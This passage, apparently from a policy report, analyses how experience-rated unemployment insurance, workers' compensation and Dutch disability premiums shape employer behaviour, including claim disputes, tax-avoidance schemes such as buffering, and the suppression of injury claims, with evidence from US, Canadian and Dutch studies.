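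An employer that plans layoffs well in advance can use a related scheme called buffering. States charge benefits to the employers that paid the worker over roughly the past year. The parent company therefore moves the workers it intends to dismiss into a new subsidiary, waits until its own wage payments are too old to count, and then has the subsidiary lay them off. Once the subsidiary closes, the state has no employer left to charge. The 2004 act was not aimed at buffering, and a rule that transfers the record of past layoffs to the new company does not help when the layoffs come after the move. Coffey and colleagues write that buffering was illegal only in states that make related companies share one account. A company that knew a year ahead that it would automate a department could use it.

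### Disputing workers' claims

When a worker applies for benefits, the state asks both the worker and the former employer why the job ended. Workers laid off for lack of work generally qualify, while those who quit or were fired for misconduct generally don't. If the two accounts differ, the state investigates and decides.

An employer that reports a genuine resignation protects the fund, and some employers have good reason to complain. Guo and Johnston note that many workers who admit they quit or were fired for cause receive benefits anyway, often even when the employer has evidence.

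Blocking a valid claim saves an employer as much as blocking an invalid one. The tax formulas are based on benefits paid, not layoffs, so halving the share of laid-off workers who claim can reduce an employer's tax as much as halving its layoffs. For the Maryland employer in the previous section, preventing one average claim would save $6,474 in tax over three years.

Consultants sell employers help with lowering their unemployment insurance taxes. In *Why Your Boss Can Block Your Unemployment Benefits*, Moynihan quotes promotional material in which one firm calls the tax "one of the only controllable payroll taxes." Equifax, which represents employers in 20 to 25 percent of all claims, advertises that these employers win 90 percent of the time and that it has cut their taxes by an average of 18 percent. Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth (2026) point out in *Employer Contestations and Access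 to Unemployment Insurance* that these figures come from Equifax's marketing.

The most detailed evidence on what employers do is from Washington State. *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2022) linked wage and claim records from 2005 to 2013. The records did not show why each job had ended, so the study left out people who moved straight to another job or stopped working. Only about 45 percent of the remaining workers, who were probably eligible, claimed benefits.

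Employers disputed about 4 percent of claims, and workers won more than 60 percent of those disputes. Disputes therefore directly stopped fewer than 2 percent of claims. If employers have a large effect on who gets benefits, it must come mainly through workers who never apply.

To measure how employers affect unemployment insurance claims, Lachowska and colleagues followed people who had lost jobs at two or more employers. If many of the same workers claim after leaving one employer but not after leaving another, the employers are probably part of the explanation. The differences between employers were large enough that raising every employer with a below-median effect on claiming to the median would increase the claim rate by 6 percentage points. Discouragement doesn't explain all of the variation, because some employers help their workers apply.

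Workers were less likely to claim unemployment insurance if their employer often disputed claims, and when an employer began disputing more claims, fewer of its workers applied. Employers whose taxes depended less on claims disputed fewer of them. These findings are fairly good evidence that experience rating leads some employers to discourage claims. Low-paid workers seem to lose the most. About 30 percent of those earning $10 an hour claimed, compared with over 50 percent of those earning $20, and employers disputed the lower-paid workers' claims almost twice as often.

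To check whether the workers who didn't claim were ineligible, Lachowska and colleagues looked at shrinking employers, where the additional departures are mostly real layoffs. They concluded that eligible people who fail to claim are a bigger problem than ineligible people who claim successfully. The published version, *Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

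Disputes may be much more common outside Washington. Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth surveyed Americans who had been unemployed between 2019 and 2024. Of the 526 who had applied for benefits, 26 percent said their employer had contested the claim, and 36 percent of those still received benefits. The gap between 26 percent and Washington's 4 percent is hard to interpret because Washington is unusually friendly to claimants and some respondents may have counted a manager's informal warning as a dispute.

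The survey also found that disputes were 11 percentage points less common in 2020, when states stopped charging employers for pandemic layoffs. This drop is consistent with the tax driving disputes, but the reasons people lost their jobs were also unusually obvious that year, which may have reduced disputes too.

Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth cite Anderson and Meyer's estimates that after Washington adopted experience rating in 1985, claims fell by 10 to 18 percent, while denials based on why a worker left the job rose by 51 to 66 percent. A drop in claims is therefore poor evidence of a drop in layoffs.

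Auray and Fuller (2020) link experience rating to low take-up through wrongful denials. As Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth summarize their account, states that wrongly deny more claims also pay benefits to a smaller share of the unemployed. Workers who expect a refusal have less reason to apply, and a refusal seems more likely when an employer is known for disputing claims. Low take-up also has other causes. *Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026) cites studies showing that only about half of eligible workers claim, and some of the rest don't know about the program or find applying too much trouble.

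To catch abusive disputes, a regulator would need to know how often each employer contests claims and how often it loses. The Labor Department does not publish national data on this. Discouragement is harder to detect because a worker who never applies leaves no claim to examine, but a state could compare claim rates across employers, as Lachowska and colleagues did.

Weakening experience rating would reduce employers' incentive to dispute claims, but also whatever deterrent the tax provides against layoffs. Alaska avoids this choice by basing an employer's rate on changes in its payroll. Employers there cannot lower their rates by blocking claims, though they may pay more when people leave voluntarily.

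### Making someone else the employer

A company that ends a temporary worker's assignment usually has no layoff on its record, because the staffing agency is the employer. The agency can pass its tax on to clients through its fees, but then they all share the cost of one client's cuts. If the agency already pays the maximum rate, another layoff may not raise anyone's tax.

Professional employer organizations (PEOs) go further and take over the payroll of a client's whole workforce. They mostly serve small businesses, which often want help with health insurance and paperwork. In 36 of the 53 programs that Coffey and colleagues surveyed in 2007, the PEO became the employer for unemployment tax purposes. Most of those programs did not transfer the client's layoff record to the PEO when the client signed up. If the client left after two or three years, it could start again at the new-employer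 rate. The roofing company could therefore use a PEO to shed its layoff record legally, which the 2004 act stops it from doing through a company of its own.

Agencies counted 9,698 professional employer organizations (PEOs) in 2007, and the industry's association estimated that they covered two to three million workers. Nobody knows how many clients joined to lower their tax rate. PEO representatives said that many clients paid more tax after joining, and that PEOs reduced layoffs by managing staff better.

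A state can prevent employers from avoiding charges through a professional employer organization (PEO) by keeping each client on its own account, which requires PEOs to report each client's wages separately. Seventeen programs did this in 2007, compared with nine to 14 in the 1990s. This should work almost by definition, since each client keeps its own record, but Coffey and colleagues did not measure whether it raised those clients' taxes or reduced their layoffs.

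A company pays no unemployment tax on independent contractors, and they normally can't claim benefits when the work stops. Not paying the tax is lawful if the contractors really run their own businesses. If the company controls their work as it would an employee's, calling them contractors is misclassification. Almost every state had already banned intentional misclassification before 2004.

The estimates of misclassification are old. At a 2005 hearing, published as *Implementation of the SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004* (2007), Representative Jim McDermott cited 1984 tax data showing that 15 percent of employers had misclassified 3.4 million workers. He also cited a 2000 study suggesting that misclassification might deny benefits to 80,000 people a year. NELP (2015) reports that audits of fewer than 2 percent of employers found 30,135 misclassified workers in the last quarter of 2002.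 Auditors may start with the employers they already suspect, so scaling that figure up to all employers could overstate the total.

States find workers misclassified as contractors through audits, or when someone applies for benefits and the agency has no record of their wages. A worker who believes contractors can't claim benefits will probably never apply, so the misclassification stays off the employer's record unless the state audits the employer.

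## Workers' compensation premiums, workplace injuries and unreported claims

Workers' compensation pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages. The evidence that its experience-rated premiums prevent injuries is somewhat better than the evidence that unemployment insurance taxes prevent layoffs. But an employer's premium depends on its claims, which can fall even if injuries don't.

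### The experience modification factor

In most American states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which collects insurers' data and recommends rates, calculates an experience modification factor for every employer large enough to qualify. About 740,000 employers qualified in 2019, according to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020). The insurer multiplies the employer's premium at class rates by this factor. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company with a payroll of $200,000 for roofers, at a class rate of $63.17 per $100 of payroll, and $70,000 for office staff, at a rate of $0.75. Its premium at class rates is $126,865. If its factor is 1.25, it pays $158,581.

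An employer's experience rating factor compares its actual losses with its expected losses, meaning those of an average employer with the same payroll in the same lines of work. It usually covers three years of losses, ending a year before the new premium starts, because insurers need time to value and report claims. The factor for 2021 therefore uses policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Preventing injuries in 2020 doesn't lower an employer's premium until 2022.

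The formula divides each loss in two. The part up to the split point, $18,000 in most states when NCCI wrote its guide, is the primary loss. Anything above that is the excess loss, which gets a much lower weight:

factor = (actual primary + W × actual excess + S) / (expected primary + W × expected excess + S)

W is the weight on excess losses and increases with the employer's size. S is a stabilizing amount that appears in both the numerator and the denominator and keeps the factor close to 1. Together they serve the same purpose as the credibility weight in the general formula.

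NCCI's sample employer has expected losses of $176,190 over three years, of which $56,172 is primary and $120,018 is excess. W is 0.14 and S is $150,615, so the denominator is $223,590. If this employer has one loss of $50,000, the primary part is $18,000 and the remaining $32,000 counts as $4,480. The numerator is then $173,095 and the factor is 0.77. If it instead has ten losses of $5,000, all $50,000 is primary and the factor is 0.90. Both factors are discounts because $50,000 is well below the expected losses. The gap is wider when total losses are close to the expected amount. Thirty-six losses of $5,000 give a factor of 1.48, while a single loss of $180,000 gives 0.86.

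NCCI favors frequency over cost for much the same reason the designers of the early plans did. An insurer pays far more when a fall kills a worker in their twenties with a spouse and three children than when it kills a worker in their fifties with no dependents, though the workplace is equally dangerous in both cases.

The weights also determine how much an employer saves by preventing each kind of injury. The sample employer's premium at class rates was $82,425 in 2017. If that stays the same, one more loss costs it the following amounts over the three years that the loss counts:

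| One more loss | Amount the formula counts | Extra premium over three years | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000, with time off work | $5,000 | $5,500 | 111% |
| $5,000, medical bills only | $1,500 | $1,700 | 33% |
| $50,000, with time off work | $22,480 | $24,900 | 50% |
| $500,000, with time off work | $50,480 | $55,800 | 11% |

The last row reflects a cap on any single loss, which is $250,000 in NCCI's example. The employer pays more than the full cost of a small injury and about a ninth of the cost of a catastrophic one. An employer that cared only about its premium would put preventing cuts and sprains ahead of preventing explosions.

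Between November 2023 and August 2024, NCCI replaced the common split point with a separate one for each of 36 states, according to the insurance broker Gallagher. The insurer SAIF explains that average claim costs differ between states, so a common split point counted a much larger share of losses as primary in some states than in others. NCCI now aims to count about 40 percent of losses as primary in every state.

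NCCI also has rules against the kind of avoidance that Congress banned in unemployment insurance in 2004. Businesses with more than 50 percent common ownership share one factor, and a company's past losses generally go with it to a new owner.

### Why small employers often have no rating

An employer qualifies for its own factor only if its premium is large enough. In one of NCCI's examples, the state requires $12,000 over the latest two years or an average of $6,000 a year over the whole look-back period. An employer below these thresholds pays the class rate whatever its record, again because a small employer's record is mostly luck. NCCI notes that a small employer may go for years without a claim and then have one injury that costs several times all the premiums it has ever paid.

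The exact threshold is a matter of convenience, though. NCCI writes that even the smallest employers' records have some predictive value, and a 2020 analysis by California's rating bureau found that past losses predicted future ones about equally well just above and just below the state's threshold.

Insurers could in principle adjust small employers' premiums without being told to, but they seem not to, so the incentive for these employers depends on the state requiring the adjustment. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) found in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* that, after a $10,000 claim, employers with a compulsory rating paid about 16 percent more in premiums, while those without one paid about 0.5 percent more.

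### What happens to claims when rating begins

Employers just above the threshold get their own rating and similar employers just below it don't, so researchers can compare the two groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for California in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* They work for the state's rating bureau, whose members are insurers. Their study covered 5,309 newly rated employers and 2,644 unrated ones of similar size in the same industries. In the first year of rating, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17 percent more among the newly rated employers.

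The bureau's news release, WCIRB (2023), lists this result first but omits the full report's statement that it is not statistically significant. The standard error in the appendix implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 41 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase. By the same estimates, the first-year gap came almost entirely from a rise of about 20 percent in claims among the unrated employers, while claims among the newly rated ones hardly changed. The newly rated employers' claims did not fall noticeably until the second and third years, when they fell by 16 and 21 percent. The two groups may also have been less alike than the design assumes, since 72 percent of the unrated employers had no claims in the four years of the study, compared with 56 percent of the newly rated ones.

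Neuhauser and colleagues had already made the same comparison for a California state commission, using about 380,000 observations. They found that by the third year experience rating had reduced claim costs by 8 to 16 percent, depending on the statistical method. The trade publication WorkCompCentral later reported the study's estimate as a 6 to 9 percent reduction in losses. These figures deserve more confidence than the 17 percent because they are based on a much larger sample.

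Zhang and colleagues' second test is also stronger than their first. They compared 14,757 employers whose factor rose from below 1 to above 1, by 34 percentage points on average, with 226,177 other rated employers. Claims fell 3 percent more among the employers whose factor rose in the year of the increase, and 8 percent more by the third year. Both differences are statistically significant.

An employer's factor usually goes up after an unusually bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a normal one even if nobody does anything about safety. To account for this regression to the mean, Zhang and colleagues measured from the year after the bad one, when claims had already dropped sharply. That probably removes most of the problem, but if the causes of the bad year faded slowly, some of the later decline would have happened anyway.

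Over three years, claims fell by an extra 8 percent at medium-sized employers and 5 percent at large ones, but only 2 percent at small ones, which may not have the money for safety improvements. Of the three industries the researchers examined separately, construction had the largest extra decline, 15 percent by the third year. Some construction projects accept bids only from contractors with a factor below a set level, and a factor of 1.25 or more can trigger a state safety inspection. Builders with bad records may therefore fear losing contracts more than paying higher premiums.

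### British Columbia and Ontario

Canadian provinces run workers' compensation through public boards, and two of them changed their experience rating in ways researchers could study. British Columbia extended it from a few dangerous industries to nearly all employers in 1986 and 1987. The board compared each firm's claim costs per dollar of payroll with its industry's and raised or lowered the firm's premium rate by at most a third. A firm with a class rate of $3 per $100 of payroll could therefore pay between $2 and $4.

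Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, followed 4,293 newly rated firms from 1983 to 1992. After rating began, total claims fell by 8.1 percent. Claims for medical care alone fell by 8.3 percent and claims for short-term disability by 8.5 percent, but claims for long-term disability rose by 33 percent. Deaths were too rare to show an effect. These are industry-level estimates. The firm-level estimates show a 21 percent fall in total claims and a 24 percent rise in long-term disability claims, but Campolieti and colleagues trust these less because they had to estimate each firm's employment from industry wages.

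Only 1.3 of the 126 claims per 1,000 workers each year were long-term, but each of these cost about $30,000 on average, compared with $1,800 for a short-term disability claim. At those averages, the rise in long-term claims cost roughly $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, and the fall in other claims saved about $10,000.

Campolieti and colleagues suspect that the scheme's design contributed to the fall in minor claims and the rise in serious ones. The board counted only costs that it paid within about 30 months, and it awarded many long-term pensions later than that. An employer could therefore keep a pension off its record by disputing the claim for long enough, but it had a strong incentive to suppress minor claims. This explains the fall in minor claims better than the rise in serious ones. Almost all the firms joined within two years, so the study has no unrated firms for comparison, and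 other changes in the same period may have affected the results.

Ontario instead gave employers a rebate or a surcharge after their claims had come in, and in 2004 it made these adjustments substantially larger for all firms. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, studied 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. After the change, claim rates fell for injuries with and without lost time, for permanent impairments, and for both sudden injuries and muscle and joint disorders, but these declines followed existing trends. Tompa and colleagues also warn that some outcomes responded only in some periods, which suggests that firms may have concentrated on managing claims and costs.

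Tompa, McLeod and Mustard (2016) compared the two provinces in *A comparative analysis of the financial incentives of two distinct experience-rating programs*. Ontario had larger reductions in claims, but British Columbia's lasted longer, according to a summary from the Institute for Work & Health, a research organization in Toronto. Mustard (2012) had earlier compared the schemes in a single sector and found that neither had a consistent effect on the growth of benefit spending, but both shifted costs onto employers with worse records. Because of that shift, the fairness argument for experience rating applies here too.

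### Why the reviews of this research disagree

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. An earlier systematic review, specifically of insurance and regulation, found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of all kinds of safety measures and did not find clear support for economic incentives. They note that this is one of the few points on which they differ from previous reviews.

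The reviews probably differ partly because of what they counted. Dyreborg and colleagues included only accidents, meaning sudden events, and left out repetitive strain and occupational disease. Experience-rating studies usually count all claims. Dyreborg and colleagues also required a trial, a comparison group or repeated measurements over time, whereas many older American studies compared large firms with small ones because large firms' premiums depend more on their own records. Campolieti and colleagues point out that large firms may be safer for other reasons, such as spreading the cost of a safety department over more workers. Dyreborg and colleagues stopped searching in July 2015, so they missed the 2016 comparison of the provinces and the California report.

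Their review also covers alternatives. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, were the most effective measures, especially when they didn't depend on a decision by the worker. Safety laws and their enforcement had smaller effects, but enforcement worked fairly consistently.

### How many injuries go unreported

An employer suppresses a claim when it pressures or persuades a worker not to report an injury or claim benefits. It may threaten the worker or offer to keep paying wages if the worker doesn't file. Prism Economics and Analysis, a Canadian consultancy, has tried to measure claim suppression in three provinces, and the results vary a great deal with the definition and the sample.

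The Institute for Work & Health (2021) and Prism surveyed 699 people in British Columbia who had been hurt at work in the previous three years. They estimated that employers suppressed between 3.7 and 13.0 percent of claims, and thought the lower end more likely. The lower figure is based on the 26 people who lost at least two days of work and did not claim because they feared trouble or their employer pressured them. The higher figure includes everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, whether or not they eventually claimed. About a third of the people who described such behavior also said their employer had helped them file.

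Many more workers failed to claim for other reasons. Among those who lost two or more days of work, 54 percent did not apply for benefits. Of those who didn't apply, 40 percent didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, 36 percent thought it wasn't worth the time, and 14 percent mentioned pressure from their employer or colleagues (people could give more than one reason).

Prism telephoned 200 injured workers in Manitoba in 2013. The Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims* reports that open suppression, such as threats or false information, affected up to 6 percent of those who did not apply for lost earnings and up to 7.7 percent of those who did not apply for medical expenses. The figure rises to 11.5 percent of respondents if it includes people who knew of a colleague with such an experience.

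Alberta Labour (2014), a blog, gives much higher numbers for Manitoba, with ranges of 6 to 30 percent for open suppression and 18 to 53 percent if continued wages count as suppression. The top of each range matches a survey of 47 workers whom Prism chose because the board had refused their claims and their files looked suspicious. Of these, 14 reported open pressure and another 11 reported continued wages. Those percentages can't be applied to injured workers in general.

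For the Ontario study, Prism reviewed files but did not interview workers. It read 100 cases from 1996 to 2012 in which the authorities had charged an employer, and found signs in 48 of them that the employer had tried to stop a claim, nine times with open threats. It also examined 2,707 claims that reported no lost time and 3,016 that workers had abandoned. Without interviews, the study can identify suspicious files but gives no rate of claim suppression.

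In all three provinces, Prism also looked for injuries that employers had reported as involving no lost time when the worker had in fact stayed home:

| Province | Workers in the main survey | Estimated suppression | No-lost-time claims that may have involved lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 699 | 3.7% to 13.0% | 4.1% to 12.1% |
| Manitoba | 200 | 6% to 11.5% | 14.3% to 35.1% |
| Ontario | None | No estimate | 5% to 10% |

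Total claims in British Columbia fell by about 8 percent after rating began. Claim suppression at the rates found in the later survey could account for much or even all of that drop, but the survey can't show that it did, because no one measured suppression before 1986.

These studies also don't show how much of the suppression comes from experience rating. Nearly half of the employers in Ontario's enforcement files had never registered with the board, so their premiums can't have been the motive. Other evidence links suppression to money. In British Columbia, 41 percent of the employers whom workers accused of suppression ran bonus schemes for accident-free workplaces, compared with 6 percent of the rest. Such a bonus gives colleagues a reason to keep an injured worker quiet. A 1995 study by Douglas Hyatt and Boris Kralj, cited by Campolieti and colleagues, found that experience-rated employers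 in Ontario were more likely than others to appeal claims.

### Telling safety from silence

Researchers can't observe unreported injuries directly, so they look for indirect evidence, such as a rise in the average cost of a claim. Suppose a factory has nine injuries that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $20,000, for an average of $2,900. The large injury is hard to hide, and the employer would rather have the insurer pay for it. If the factory hides three of the small ones, the average cost of the remaining seven rises to about $3,700. If better safety prevents large and small injuries in equal proportion, the average stays the same.

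Neuhauser and colleagues found that newly rated employers had fewer claims but no change in cost per claim, and concluded that claims fell because workplaces became safer, not because more injuries went unreported. This is decent evidence, but the average cost could also have stayed the same if employers hid low-cost claims, which raises the average, and brought injured workers back sooner, which lowers it.

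In British Columbia, the average cost of a claim for medical care alone rose by $41 after experience rating began. That is a large increase, since such claims averaged $83 over the whole period. Employers may have caused it by hiding the cheapest injuries or by reporting more serious ones as if nobody had missed work. Rising medical prices might also have contributed.

Another test compares severe injuries with minor ones, because an employer can give a worker with a cut finger a bandage and $50 but can't easily conceal an amputation. If experience rating makes workplaces safer, both severe and minor injuries should fall. If employers are just hiding injuries, only minor claims should fall.

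The California results pass this test. Zhang and colleagues found that after an employer's factor rose above 1, its lost-time claims fell by 11 percent more than those of other employers, compared with 8 percent for all claims. The British Columbia results do not pass, because long-term disability claims rose while minor claims fell.

Lost time is an imperfect measure of severity, which makes the California result less convincing. Whether a worker with a sprained back is recorded as missing work can depend on whether the employer offers light duties or keeps paying wages. The Canadian files suggest that employers do report lost-time injuries as less serious ones. But such misreporting alone would not change the total number of claims, which also fell in California. Deaths and amputations would be the clearest test, but they are so rare that even a study of 4,293 firms over ten years could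 not detect an effect on deaths.

Experience rating probably prevents some injuries. The better estimates for American employers put the reduction in claims or losses at roughly 5 to 10 percent, but some unknown part of that comes from injuries being concealed.

### Whether to keep rating employers on claims

Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's workers' compensation appeal tribunal, wants the province to phase out experience rating. Petrie thinks that it gives employers a large financial reason to suppress claims and that it has not made workplaces safer. WorkSafeBC, the province's board, disagrees and regards the system as an incentive to reduce injuries (MacLeod, 2025, *WorkSafeBC’s Failures ‘a Major Embarrassment,’ Says Report*). NCCI makes the same case for the American system and adds that employers gain by helping injured people return to work.

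Groups representing injured workers see that last incentive differently. Injured Workers Online (2017) argues that an employer facing a surcharge can turn it into a rebate only by stopping or minimizing a worker's benefits, and that this leads to video surveillance, pressure on doctors and hostile disputes. On a separate page about experience rating, the group also contends that the system encourages employers to give their most dangerous jobs to temporary agencies.

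Petrie estimates that 45,000 lost-time injuries went unreported in British Columbia in 2019, according to The Safety Mag's *‘Moral crisis’*. That figure includes people who had never heard of the benefits. If pressure played a part in 14 percent of these cases, as it did in the survey, it affected about 6,000 of them. That is still a lot of people, but abolishing experience rating would do little for the others, who mostly need better information.

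Petrie's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. An employer in British Columbia can be fined $6,557 for a first failure to report a lost-time injury. MacLeod reports that in 2024 the board decided 20,264 claims for which the employer had filed no report, and investigated none of those employers for failing to report. From 2018 to 2021, it opened 927 investigations into whether employers had discouraged reporting, and four led to penalties. If the board fined one employer for every 100 unreported injuries, the expected fine would be about $66 per unreported injury, far less than a typical lost-time claim costs.

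In 2024 WorkSafeBC set up a dedicated team, which now has six officers. In its first year the team carried out 60 investigations and found violations in 14. Ten employers got warning letters and four paid penalties totaling about $27,000. This is an improvement, but hardly enough to deter an employer who faces a large surcharge.

A board can also make injuries harder to hide by getting reports from someone other than the employer. Newfoundland and Labrador pays for prompt medical reports, so the board often hears from the doctor before the worker has filed a claim. An AI regulator that relied on developers to report their own incidents would face the same problem of underreporting, and might need reports from users or hospitals.

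Other remedies change what the premium depends on. In most of its states, NCCI counts only 30 percent of a claim that involves medical bills alone, so employers have less reason to pay those bills themselves without reporting the injury. But the discount also gives them a reason to hide lost time. For the sample employer, a $5,000 injury adds $5,500 to premiums if the worker misses work and $1,700 if the worker doesn't, so keeping the lost time off the record saves the employer $3,800.

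Manitoba's consultants recommended a less aggressive rate model that might also reward prevention and return-to-work programs, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Manitoba takes measures to address claim suppression, review assessment rate model*. Petrie similarly points to Yukon, which pools costs among employers and bases its incentives on hazard control. Under such a scheme, an employer gains nothing by keeping an injured worker from filing a claim. But inspectors then have to know which precautions work, as they had to under the old schedule rating of factories.

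A board could go further than NCCI's discount and rate employers only on severe injuries, which are the hardest to hide but are also rare. At the rates in the British Columbia study, a firm with 100 workers would have 12 or 13 claims of all kinds a year, but only one long-term disability claim about every eight years. A three-year record would usually contain no such claims, whether or not the firm was careful.

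## Disability premiums in the Netherlands and short-contract charges in France

Dutch disability insurance, roughly speaking, charges employers only for severe events. French unemployment insurance does nearly the opposite. In some industries, it counts the end of almost every short contract against the employer, even if the contract lasted only a day. Both countries have changed their rules several times, so researchers can compare what employers did with and without the charge.

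### How Dutch employers came to pay for disability benefits

The Dutch disability scheme dates from 1967 and covers lost earnings from any illness or injury, whether or not work caused it. Enrollment peaked at 12 percent of the labor force in the 1990s. De Groot and Koning (2016) write in *Assessing the Effects of Disability Insurance Experience Rating* that the scheme had become an attractive alternative to unemployment for firms as well as workers. An employer could move a sick worker it no longer wanted onto the scheme and leave others to pay for the benefits.

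In 1996 the government made employers pay for the first year of a worker's sick leave. Two years later it began to set each employer's disability premium according to the benefits that its former workers drew. Finland is the only other country that does this in a public disability scheme. The original Dutch formula was:

disability risk = one year's benefits for former workers who joined the scheme in the past five years / average yearly wage bill over the same five years

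premium rate = minimum rate + disability risk, up to a maximum rate

The premium is based on figures from two years earlier. Suppose a company has a steady wage bill of €3 million and a former worker draws €10,000 a year in disability benefits. Two years later the company's rate rises by a third of a percentage point, which adds €10,000 to its annual premium. It pays this extra amount for five years, which covers the worker's first five years of benefits in full. If the company has just halved its wage bill, it pays only €5,000 extra, because the rate applies to current wages. The American unemployment tax also gives shrinking employers a discount.

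Dutch employers have few ways to block a disability claim, because it follows automatically once the period of sick pay ends, but they can get the worker back to work before then. Since 2002 they have also had to draw up a rehabilitation plan with the sick worker, and the benefits agency accepts a claim only with a report on how the plan went.

### What happened when the charge began, and when it stopped

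Many employers didn't know about the new premiums until they had to pay them. Koning (2005) found in *Estimating the Impact of Experience Rating on the Inflow into Disability Insurance* that after employers saw their premium go up, 15 percent fewer of their workers went onto disability benefits. Van Sonsbeek and Gradus later estimated an effect of about the same size using sector-level data. Other research on the early reforms links experience rating to less sick leave.

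Employers reacted to a higher bill much like the Florida employers who cut jobs when their unemployment tax fell due. The 15 percent may therefore partly reflect surprise, since employers that already understood the scheme would have had less reason to change their behavior when the bill arrived.

In 2003 the government stopped rating small firms on their own records and began charging them a sector rate. A firm counted as small if its wage bill was below 15 times the average worker's wage, or below 25 times from 2004. De Groot and Koning used data on about 250,000 firms to compare these small firms with larger ones that kept their individual rates.

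Before the charge was removed, 0.74 percent of small firms' workers went onto disability benefits each year. Removing it raised that share by about 0.05 percentage points, or 7 percent. The share of recipients who left benefits within a year also fell from 24.7 to 21.7 percent, or by about 12 percent. This fall occurred only among people with a partial disability, who were presumably the easiest to find work for.

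De Groot and Koning found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 2001, which supports their result. But when they left out firms with fewer than five or more than 250 workers to make the two groups more alike, the estimated effect on new disability cases fell by about half. The true effect on small firms may therefore be closer to 3 or 4 percent than to 7.

Even a 7 percent difference is far too small for an individual firm to notice. At a rate of 0.74 percent a year, a firm with ten workers has a new disability case about once in 14 years. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had records on millions of workers.

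The maximum premium weakened the incentive here too. Among firms with similar records, those already paying the maximum had more workers going onto benefits and fewer coming off them.

### Why bringing the charge back had no effect

The government began rating small firms again in 2008. This time de Groot and Koning found no effect on how many people went onto disability benefits or how long they stayed on them.

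The most likely reason is that in 2005 the government had extended employers' responsibility for sick pay from one year to two. If a permanent employee who earns €30,000 a year is ill for two years, the employer must pay at least €42,000 in sick pay before the disability premium changes, since the legal minimum is 70 percent of wages. The premium's range had also narrowed, and from 2006 the scheme excluded people who had lost less than 35 percent of their earning capacity.

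De Groot and Koning tested these explanations by reanalysing the 2003 reform without the workers whom the later rules would have excluded. Dropping those with minor disabilities changed little. When they also dropped people who had left the scheme within a year, the effect on new cases shrank from 0.05 to 0.03 percentage points, and the effect on first-year exits disappeared. Much of the effect of experience rating evidently came from people who could recover fairly soon, and after 2005 those people were still on sick pay.

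This explains part of the difference between 2003 and 2008, though probably not all of it. The comparison between small and large firms is also less reliable after 2005, because small firms responded to the longer sick-pay period by buying more private insurance, while larger firms didn't. Employers may have ignored a small, late charge because they already faced a large, immediate one, so the 2008 result doesn't prove that they ignore such charges in general. De Groot and Koning cite Finnish evidence consistent with this explanation, in which a lump sum payable as soon as a worker went onto disability benefits had a markedly larger effect than ordinary experience rating.

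### Extending the charge to temporary workers

Dutch employers had much less reason to worry about temporary workers falling ill. An agency worker's contract ends when the worker falls ill, and a fixed-term contract may run out during the illness. Unless the employer has opted out of the public insurance, the benefits agency then pays the worker and organizes the return to work. Until 2014, the premiums for this insurance depended only on the employer's sector.

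A reform that year introduced individual rates that depended on firm size. Firms with a wage bill above 100 times the average wage pay according to their own record, and those with a wage bill below ten times the average wage pay the sector's rate. Firms in between pay a mixture of the two, similar to credibility weighting. The same reform removed individual rating for permanent employees at the smallest firms and reduced it at medium-sized ones.

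The number of temporary workers going onto disability benefits fell sharply. But the reform also introduced stricter health criteria for staying on sickness benefits after the first year, and Pierre Koning and colleagues estimate that experience rating contributed almost nothing to the fall. Jansen, Angelini and colleagues (2025) report that estimate in *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* and examine what employers did for sick workers.

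The data came from surveys in 2008, 2012 and 2015, which went to everyone in the country who had reached nine months of sick leave during a two-month period. About 35 percent responded. The final sample had 12,523 people, including 3,011 temporary workers. Respondents reported whether their employer had changed their tasks, arranged a gradual return, adapted the workplace or done anything else to help.

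The share of temporary workers who got such help rose from 26.8 to 31.8 percent at medium and large firms, where the new charge applied, and fell from 28.3 to 25.0 percent at small firms, where it didn't. However, only 332 of the temporary workers were at small firms, and Jansen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They also found none among permanent employees when the reform weakened or removed their employers' individual rates.

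The study could have missed an effect, because people whose employers helped them early may have gone back to work before the ninth month, and the 2015 survey came only a year after the reform. The scheme itself is also flawed. Under the public insurance, the employer pays a higher premium if a temporary worker stays ill, but the benefits agency is responsible for getting that worker back to work. The employer can avoid this problem by leaving the public insurance and managing the case itself or through a private insurer.

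Only 3 percent of firms had opted out of public sick-leave insurance in 2012, but by 2015 about 28 percent of the temporary workers in the survey had an employer that had done so. Jansen and colleagues attribute a significant part of this shift to experience rating. Temporary workers at firms that had opted out were 11 percentage points more likely to get help, though this may be because firms that were already good at helping people were the ones that opted out. Earlier research on disability insurance found that low-risk firms were the most likely to opt out. If enough of them do, the public scheme has to recover its costs from the firms with the worst records.

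### Hiring healthy people and protecting small firms

An employer that pays for any illness can also save money by not hiring people who seem likely to fall ill. A Finnish study by Hawkins and Simola found such selective hiring. But Jansen and colleagues also cite evidence from Sweden and Austria, where changes in firms' insurance coverage for sick pay affected absence but not hiring. They suggest that some Dutch firms may also discourage people from calling in sick, much as some Canadian employers suppress injury claims.

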